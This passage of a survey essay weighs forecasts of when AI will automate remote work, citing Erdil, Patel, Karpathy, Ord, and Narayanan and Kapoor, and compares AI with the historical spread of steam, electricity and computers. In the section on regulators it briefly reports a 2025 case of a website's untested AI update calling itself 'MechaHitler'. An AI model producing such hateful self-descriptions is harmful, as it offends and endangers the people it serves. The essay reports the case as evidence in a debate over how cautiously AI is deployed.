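Erdil thought the likeliest path was one where the growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles. If the rate falls by a fraction f per doubling, each doubling takes s = 1/(1 − f) times as long as the one before, and the wait is:

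years = D × (sⁿ − 1) / (s − 1)

Here D is the length of the first doubling in years, n is the number of doublings needed, and s is how many times longer each doubling takes than the one before. With no slowdown, the wait is D × n. With a 30% slowdown, s is 1.43, so if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third two years and the seventh more than eight. The total wait grows from under 8 years to 33. With a 50% slowdown, growth is linear.

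The same calculation can start from the combined 2026 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, $100 billion a year. The target is again 200 times that amount. Todd's lowest and highest growth rates, 3.2-fold and eightfold a year, are the slow and fast cases.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | $100 billion in 2024, doubling yearly | $100 billion in July 2026, growing 3.2-fold a year at first | $100 billion in July 2026, growing eightfold a year at first |
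|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 years | 4.6 years (2031) | 2.5 years (2029) |
| 10% | 11 years | 6.6 years (2033) | 3.7 years (2030) |
| 20% | 18 years | 11 years (2037) | 6 years (2032) |
| 30% | 33 years | 20 years (2046) | 11 years (2037) |
| 50% (straight line) | 199 years | 119 years (2145) | 66 years (2092) |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% didn't matter, because any slowdown would push the date out by decades. That was too strong even in 2025, since a 10% slowdown gives only 11 years. With the 2026 figures it is clearly wrong. To get back to the mid-2040s, the slowdown would now have to be about 30% per doubling, starting from the lower growth rate.

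The columns do not measure quite the same thing, because Nvidia sells chips and the other two companies sell AI. But Erdil also put the whole AI industry's revenue in spring 2025 in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. Two companies alone reached $100 billion about fifteen months later. AI revenue therefore grew faster than the trend he was extrapolating, although he had expected it to grow more slowly.

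A slowdown could still come. By Erdil's numbers, $20 trillion is almost a fifth of world output, so customers could not keep multiplying their spending for long unless AI made the economy much larger.

Revenue is also an imperfect sign of what AI can do. Competition might push the price of AI work so far below the wages it replaces that AI could do every remote job without ever earning $20 trillion. Slow adoption would also hold revenue down, even if AI were already capable of the work. For both reasons, the revenue method gives later dates than a forecast of capability alone.

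### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that people find easy, such as recognising a face or crossing a cluttered room, have often been hard for machines, even though machines can easily do long multiplication. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The usual explanation is that evolution refined the brain for seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, but has had almost no time to do the same for arithmetic.

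Erdil therefore predicted that AI's advantage over people in speed and cost would keep shrinking as it moves on to tasks that suit the brain better. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, but they are only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research that OpenAI's Deep Research tool does. AI that can only just do a whole remote job might be no faster or cheaper than the person it replaces, at least at first.

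He concluded that automating remote work would initially take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. His estimate of 20 years rests largely on when that much computing power will exist:

- A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴.
- At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, equal to four million brains.
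- If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, computing power will reach 10²⁶ in about 2045, more than ten times the total for all human brains.

This date depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) draws on Epoch AI data in which the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, counting from the end of 2024, capacity would match all human brains after 11 doublings, in mid-2031, and reach Erdil's 10²⁶ in 2033. Shortages of money and electricity will probably slow that growth, but only a very large slowdown would delay reaching 10²⁶ until 2045. On Erdil's own reasoning, less capacity would also be enough, because remote workers are a minority of the world's people.

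The figure for the brain is a guess. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 1999 estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that was ten times higher, at 10¹⁶. Using his estimate would add 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the current pace.

Erdil also cited revenue as evidence that AI was not yet much more productive than people. The AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100 (then a standard Nvidia AI chip) or equivalent. That is close to world output per person, and it had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved enormously. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI had automated much of the economy, and thought the figure might fall.

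Revenue per unit of computing power seems to have risen by roughly 40% in 2025. The leading companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold that year, while computing capacity, which doubles every seven months, grows 3.3-fold a year. This comparison is rough because the revenue comes from a few companies and the capacity belongs to the whole world.

### Whether research effort alone can drive progress

The AI Futures Project's early dates depend on the research feedback loop, which is probably where Erdil disagrees most deeply with people who expect AGI soon. He doubts that AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could speed up progress tenfold, a scenario forecasters call a software-only singularity.

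Erdil is doubtful partly because a researcher does much more than write code and reason about results. He expects the rest of the work to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. If so, AI research won't be automated years before everything else, and the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research will start too late to bring transformative AI much closer.

Erdil also thinks progress requires more chips and real-world data, as well as more ideas. Experiments use a lot of computing power, especially for methods that work only at large scale, so a million extra researchers sharing the same chips would soon have to wait for them. He expects the supply of chips and data to grow quickly only once AI has automated enough of the economy to produce them faster.

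Erdil admitted that these arguments "are not very strong". In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, AI methods would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

The argument also leaves out AI that is far smarter and faster than any person. Such a system might choose its experiments well enough to need far fewer of them, which would make the shortage of chips matter less.

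By November 2026 Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind and become less confident of a long wait. In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%. His earlier estimate was about the same or lower, for a period more than three times as long. His median for full automation is now 2040, five years earlier than in 2025. He puts the chance of AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, on the same podcast, puts it above 50%.

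A 20% chance of something so extreme within about two years is hardly a sceptical forecast. The two men agreed that society needs a plan for it, whichever number is right.

Erdil does expect the economy to lag behind. In 2025, his median estimate for when American growth would exceed 5% a year was 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued for a fairly long timeline in June 2025 because AI had not got better at the work he gave it. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the results five out of ten. In an essay on his site (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he blamed the models' inability to keep learning after their training ends.

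Patel compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, each student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next student, who must then play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. Nobody would learn that way, he argued, but users have no other way to teach a language model. A model picks up a user's preferences during a session but loses them when the session ends.

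For this reason Patel thought that fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that the difference was one of degree. People learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could in principle do the same. Current AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs many more examples, but it is improving in both respects. Greenblatt also expected companies to automate AI research before AI could match the best people at learning from few examples. AI might then find the missing method itself.

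Patel was still doubtful in December 2025. AI companies were paying for custom exercises to teach their models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he argued that this would be a waste of effort if a system that learned like a person were close.

He has since changed his mind about the date. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks the models are less productive because they can't learn, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. The essay is about AI improving itself, much the same route to superintelligence that Greenblatt and one of the *AI 2027* team had suggested in their replies to him.

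In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord also compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but couldn't yet run Apple. Some knowledge comes only from living through events, and running more copies of the AI doesn't make those events happen sooner. He thinks the need for experience could add anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

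### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years and later ran AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes him setting a high standard for agents, which he described as something like an employee or intern you would hire. By that standard, he thought the agents of the time had no working memory and could not use computers reliably, and he said they "just don't work". He called himself "five to ten times pessimistic" only in comparison with many public predictions (Fortune, 2025).

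Within three months, Karpathy had reversed his view of coding agents. He went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He thought the models had crossed a threshold of coherence that month, though they still made the mistakes of a hasty junior developer, such as building on a wrong assumption without checking it or writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026), he describes an agent finishing in 30 minutes a project that would once have taken a weekend.

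By October 2026 he was writing that some projects that would have taken leading experts years now took weeks, but that only a small group had access to the systems that made this possible. Most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He does not seem to have replaced his estimate of a decade with a new date. His change of mind was about programming, so it doesn't settle when AI will be able to do a general employee's work.

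### Which limits from 2025 still hold

Most of the 2025 claims about what AI could not do in software are now out of date. Karpathy's remark that agents don't work was out of date for coding within weeks. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt noted that AI could not match a software engineer who had three hours for a task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI now often completes enormous software projects if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. The post raises its author's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, so full automation is still more likely than not to come later.

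AI's limits in ordinary work have been more persistent. Patel has changed his forecast date, but he thinks AI still cannot learn on the job. *New MIT research overturns prior view* (MIT FutureTech, April 2026) cited findings that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. In Hong's tests later that year, the leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Ord doubts that reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, will carry over to the rest of the economy. An AI that learned to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. People who expect AGI soon can reply that AI won't need so many attempts once its general reasoning improves or AI researchers invent a better way for it to learn. The case for a long wait now depends heavily on this dispute, and much less on the claim that agents can't manage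 long tasks.

Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The results will soon test his use of Moravec's paradox, because if he is right, AI will be catching up quickly at the kind of task that is hard for it according to the paradox.

Forecasters with long timelines have revised their estimates, and so have others. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a group of well-known forecasters, including Erdil, and finds that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Several of them had chosen later dates during 2025. None of the individuals whose longer timelines are described here now gives a median fifteen or more years away, although the LEAP panel's figure of 2050 is well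 beyond that.

### Planning for a wide spread of dates

Ord thinks choosing between short and long timelines is a mistake. In March 2026 he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval running from three years to a hundred. His median was the same when he spoke to Wiblin in July. He sets a high bar for transformative AI, which must be able to take over the world if it wanted to and must be at least doubling the pace of scientific progress.

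Ord has two main reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that most of the others are wrong. Second, many of them have wide ranges themselves. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord examined peaked in 2028, but gave only a 27% chance of AI matching top experts by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ended after 2050.

Ord compares a government that counts on transformative AI arriving late to the mayor of a town beside a volcano who hears of a 20% chance of an eruption next year and carries on as normal. He concludes that governments should prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because they will be least ready if it comes early.

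But Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take years, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick alternative, its expected benefit is still about eight times as large. Even for someone who puts that chance at 80%, it should be twice as large.

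The arithmetic works only if long projects are that much more valuable. If a long project would do 50% more good than the quick alternative, Ord's odds give it a small advantage (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), but an 80% chance of early arrival makes it a poor choice (1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3). One reader of *Broad Timelines* on LessWrong accepted the wide range of dates but thought most people should concentrate on the early ones. Ord agrees that work on near-term risks has an extra advantage, because fewer people are doing it now than will be later.

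His case for a wide range also depends on treating the experts who disagree as about equally reliable. If new evidence favours one group, the range should shift towards their dates. Erdil and Patel both moved their forecasts earlier during 2026, and a forecast based on the spread of expert opinion should take that into account.

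## The case that transformation takes decades after the invention

Even if AGI arrives within a few years, the economy might take decades to change much. People who expect this accept that AI may keep improving quickly, but they think it will take much longer to turn it into useful products, learn to use them and reorganise work around them. They compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and computers, which spread across most of the economy, kept improving and prompted further inventions.

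The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave this view its name. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the word to reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. The writer Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), objected that anything on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly conceded this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they said they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but that title wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against.

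### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The essay separates AI methods, applications and adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor think progress on different timescales. They later split adoption into people learning to use a tool and organisations or legal systems changing to suit it. The stages and examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, and the limits come from his and Kapoor's other writing.

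| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, data from real-world use, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | A code editor that uses AI | The work of turning a model into a useful product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | The time people take to learn new tools and habits |
| Adaptation | Software personalised for each user | Changes to organisations, laws and norms, which often need many parties to agree |

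They argue that better methods do little to ease the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems caused by failing to modernise it have become obvious. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that no AI system, however capable, can do a medical researcher's whole job unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients. They think people shouldn't and won't allow this.

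AI may also leave the slowest parts of a job unchanged. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and AI makes two years of laboratory analysis instant, the drug still takes eight years. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see this repeatedly, because earlier waves of technology have already sped up the easy parts of most work and regulation often protects the slow parts. In law and science, competition can also cancel out the gain. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit prepare longer arguments, each has to do more to keep up.

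The stages can also hold back AI's abilities. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how a self-driving car has to meet rare situations on real roads before its developers can fix its failures, and how the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, infers that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the last. It also mentions the counter-argument that a system that becomes superhuman at coding may pick up general skills and then need much less feedback from other fields. If so, AI's abilities could grow much faster than its use.

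Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm, partly because of regulators such as the FDA, which approves medical devices in the United States. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds with a case from 2025, in which a very influential website released an untested update to its AI, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The case shows that caution isn't universal, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals and banks, the kind of users Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

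### A forecast about impact, not a date for AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor use "decades" to mean the time until AI has transformed the economy and society. They call this the median outcome but give no probabilities. They also give no date for AGI, and they don't expect people to know when somebody has built it, because whether AI outperforms people at most jobs depends on how those jobs are organized as well as on the AI system.

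People at the AI Futures Project have asked Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much as it did in 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. In Scott Alexander's terms, they forecast a diffusion gap of decades, while his own median is about ten years.

The argument also applies only to effects that depend on wide adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a criminal who uses AI for a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise, so serious harm could come long before large economic benefits. For such harm, they rely on a separate argument about whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

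### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

Electricity is the main precedent for this view. Thomas Edison built generating stations at Pearl Street in Manhattan and Holborn in London in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. But *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Steam engines still provided about 80%.

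In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room. In many factories, turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

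Electric drive developed in three steps:

- One large motor replaced the steam engine, and everything else stayed the same. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms.
- Each group of machines got its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, so managers could shut down one department without stopping the others. Architects could also put workshops in separate wings, which a central shaft could not easily reach.
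- Each machine got its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Managers could now arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them, and overhead cranes could go anywhere in the building.

Salesmen at first promised that electric motors would save coal, and motors that each drove a group of machines typically did cut coal use by 20–25%. But energy made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. Rearranging the factory was worth much more. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories that switched to electric drive often produced 20–30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric motors even if they had needed several times as much power as belts and shafts.

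These gains took another twenty years to appear in national figures. The table combines Devine's shares with the productivity indexes he took from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
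| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David likewise finds that electricity's share of factory power reached about half around 1920, some 40 years after the first power stations. Productivity gains took even longer. Output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919, even as electricity went from a curiosity to the main source of factory power. It grew by 5.6% a year in the next decade. American factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and 8% more capital.

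So the share of electric power cannot by itself explain the timing. Devine's explanation is that motors on individual machines became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. Nobody collected statistics on this, so he infers it from engineers' debates, textbooks and machine tool design, but it fits the productivity figures well.

Electrification probably didn't produce the whole surge. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation and compare American and British industry in the same period. American wages had also risen sharply after the war while immigration fell, which gave managers another reason to save labour.

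### Why factories took forty years

Few owners were willing to write off equipment that still worked, so the new layouts spread mainly through new factories. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with electric motors in 1962. Individual motors also cost more at first, because each had to handle its own machine's maximum demand, while a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group. A factory with individual motors often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to say which system was better without knowing all the conditions in a given factory.

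Technical obstacles also remained. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 one engineer called for them to redesign everything around the motor. A 1928 textbook described this as only a trend. Cheap power also took time to arrive. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, they bought the electricity for 57% of it from utilities, whose steam turbines and alternating current had made large central stations much cheaper to run. Slow managers therefore explain only part of the delay, although a good motor existed from 1885.

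Buying motors didn't automatically give factories better layouts, and some sellers tried to help. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar effort at OpenAI, whose "forward deployed engineers" work with customers such as the tractor-maker John Deere to fit AI into their operations.

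### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that until 1830 steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. It added about 0.2 points a year between 1830 and 1850, when Britain was building railways, and its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent.

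Steam is a weaker precedent for this case, because much of the delay seems to have come from the engine itself. Watt's engines burned a great deal of coal, and water power remained competitive for decades. Crafts concluded that steam realised its potential only when high-pressure engines spread after 1850. Devine points out that factories could switch from water to steam with far less change in layout than electricity brought. They switched because steam was cheaper, or because it worked all year and didn't need a river.

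If AI is more like steam than electricity, its effects depend mainly on how quickly it becomes better and cheaper. Someone who expects AI to keep improving at its recent pace would then expect a much shorter delay.

### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by almost 3% a year between the late 1940s and 1973, but it grew by about 1.5% a year from then until 1995, while companies were buying huge numbers of computers. Economists called this the Solow paradox.

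David thought electricity could explain it. He noted that Edison's lamp and first power stations were as old in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors, which he dated to 1969 and 1970, were in 1990. An observer in 1900 would also have found electricity's effect on factories disappointing, twenty years before the surge. David developed the comparison further in *Computer and Dynamo*, which treats the two machines as "general purpose engines" around which economies reorganise.

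He soon proved largely right. From 1995 to 2004, American output per hour grew by about 3% a year, and economists gave computers and software much of the credit. This is one of the few times someone has argued that gains were still to come and they then appeared. But they didn't last as long as electricity's. Growth fell to around 1.5% a year after 2004, while manufacturing output per hour grew by an average of about 3% a year for more than three decades after 1919.

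Firms also had to reorganise to benefit from computers. In *Beyond Computation* (2000), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt reviewed studies of individual firms and found that companies benefited most from computers where managers had also changed how people worked, for instance by giving teams more authority to make decisions. But reorganising does not explain all of the 25 years between the microprocessor and the boom, because computers also became vastly cheaper and more powerful in that time, and the internet arrived.

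Crafts doubted that the productivity paradox existed. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2002), he calculated that computers had contributed more to growth in their early decades than steam had, and at least as much as electricity. If his figures are right, the puzzle is why economists had expected more so soon.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the apparent delay may be a measurement error. When a company adopts a new general-purpose technology, it spends money and staff time on training and new ways of working. National accounts would count a new building as output, but they mostly don't count these investments, even though they also bring returns for years. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out the consequences of this omission in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

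Imagine a company with 100 workers and sales of $10 million a year. For two years, ten workers stop making the product and redesign the company's work around AI. Each year's redesign is worth $1 million to the company. In the third year they return to making the product, and the new methods raise sales to $11 million.

| Year | Sales | Unmeasured investment | Sales plus investment | Official output per worker |
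|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | None | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $11 million | None | $11 million | $110,000 |

On the official measure, productivity falls by 10%, stays there for a year and then rises by 22%, so its graph looks roughly like the letter J. If statisticians counted the investment, measured productivity would stay flat for two years and then rise by 10%.

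They make the opposite mistake in year 3 if they measure efficiency, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. They count the extra $1 million of sales but not the $2 million investment that helped produce it, so they mistake an ordinary return on investment for a gain in efficiency. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected the American figures for unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software, the level of efficiency at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

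The J-curve explains why productivity can look worse than it is, but the company in the example still needs two years to reorganise. The theory also makes early statistics on AI hard to use as evidence, because weak productivity growth might mean that companies are investing heavily in new ways of working or that AI isn't much use to them. To tell which, economists need to look for the investment, such as the hours staff spend redesigning their work.

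### From the cases to a number of years

Electricity and computers best support Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim. In both cases, people could buy a working machine long before they knew how to organise work around it. The largest gains came from that reorganisation, and just replacing the old machine with the new one brought little. Steam also took a long time to produce large gains, but mostly for other reasons.

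The length of the delay is much less certain than its existence. Steam took 60 to 100 years to have a clear effect on productivity, electricity in factories took about 40, and computers took about 25. Three cases can't establish a trend, though they are at least consistent with delays getting shorter. And there is no agreed way to choose the year in which the clock starts for AI. A delay of 25 to 40 years gives these dates:

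- 2037 to 2052, if it starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests
- 2047 to 2062, if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022
- 2059 to 2074, if it starts in 2034, Alexander's median for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs

The projected dates vary by more than twenty years depending on when the count starts. David counts electricity's delay from the first power stations, when the technology was still crude, and the same rule would suggest one of the two earlier starts for AI. If so, some of the delay is already over. The projections also depend on the assumption that AI spreads no faster than electricity or computers did, which many people dispute.

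In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of their thesis a "very weak claim" that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. Few people would deny this. The claim that these steps will take decades is much stronger, and it rests mainly on a handful of past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that history yields a precise figure.

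### What would change their minds

Many readers became interested in the essay when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these readers had misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Progress slower or faster than METR's trend would also be little evidence either way.

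Evidence from the economy should matter more. In May 2026 they discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI was affecting the labour market slowly. He pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Those figures rule out a transformation by spring 2026. But someone who expects AGI in 2028 would predict the same figures for 2026, so they are weak evidence for either view over the other.

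Their original essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A new capability could be evidence against these two predictions.

The essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement, which is the research feedback loop taken to its limit. In their guide, they explained that they didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. Their most important admission is in a footnote, where they write that their "whole thesis might be wrong" and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they think they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

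By July 2026, this condition no longer appeared only in footnotes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denied that anything a company achieves in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

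The two positions differ. If obstacles outside AI systems set the pace, self-improvement would speed up the methods stage and leave the other three largely unchanged. Treating self-improvement as a possible end to the whole framework means accepting that sufficiently capable AI might get round those obstacles, for instance by doing the redesigning itself. Electric motors could not plan a better factory, so managers had to work that out over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't said how capable AI would have to be for this difference to matter.

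They have begun to look for evidence. In 2025, they planned to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform particular fields. Passing such a threshold would test their claims about non-technical obstacles much more severely, since AI's shortcomings could no longer explain slow change. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement, the pace of AI's spread and the obstacles that slow its effects. They still expect the pace of transformation to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly AI improves.

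## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Electricity took about 40 years to raise factory productivity and computers took about 25, but those delays are a poor guide to AI if new technologies now spread much faster. Over the last two centuries, newer inventions have generally reached countries sooner than older ones did. AI has also reached more people in its first few years than the personal computer or the internet did. But most people still use AI for only a small part of their work.

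### Two centuries of adoption lags

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The technologies ranged from steamships and railways to hospital scanners and the internet.

The date a country started using a technology can be estimated from the shape of its growth curve. Use tends to grow very quickly at first and then settle down, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently. For steam and motor merchant ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lag was 25 years for the United States, 80 for Argentina, 113 for Japan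 and 171 for Nigeria.

The method often fails, putting adoption more than ten years before the invention in almost a third of the 1,278 cases with enough data. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 cases, with an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35. The final version of the paper, published two years later (Comin and Hobijn 2010), gives an average of 45 years.

They also found that a technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years, on average, to reach countries. The trend was about as strong before 1950 as after, so it began long before digital technology.

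Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, have since extended this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, they find an average lag of 41 years, but the lags vary greatly.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
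| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Solar power and electric cars are recent inventions with long lags, perhaps because they needed more infrastructure and government support than digital technologies did. The trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to all the cases is:

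ln(lag in years) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

The trend gives about 39 years for a technology invented in 1882, 14 years for one invented in 1973 and 8 years for one invented in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eight years is only a rough guide, because the year of invention explains slightly less than half of the variation. Also, the three newest technologies in the data are all mobile networks, for which the economists counted everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they used it.

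An adoption lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before it uses the technology heavily. American factories, for example, had electric motors decades before their big productivity gains. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they start to use new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them.

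In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies don't follow the usual S-shaped curve of adoption when the measure includes how much each user does with them. That curve levels off as the last users join.

AI has already arrived in most countries in the sense these studies measure, since people can use it on phones and computers they already own. Its effect on the economy will depend much more on how intensively people use it than on when it arrived.

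### Counting people, firms, hours and money

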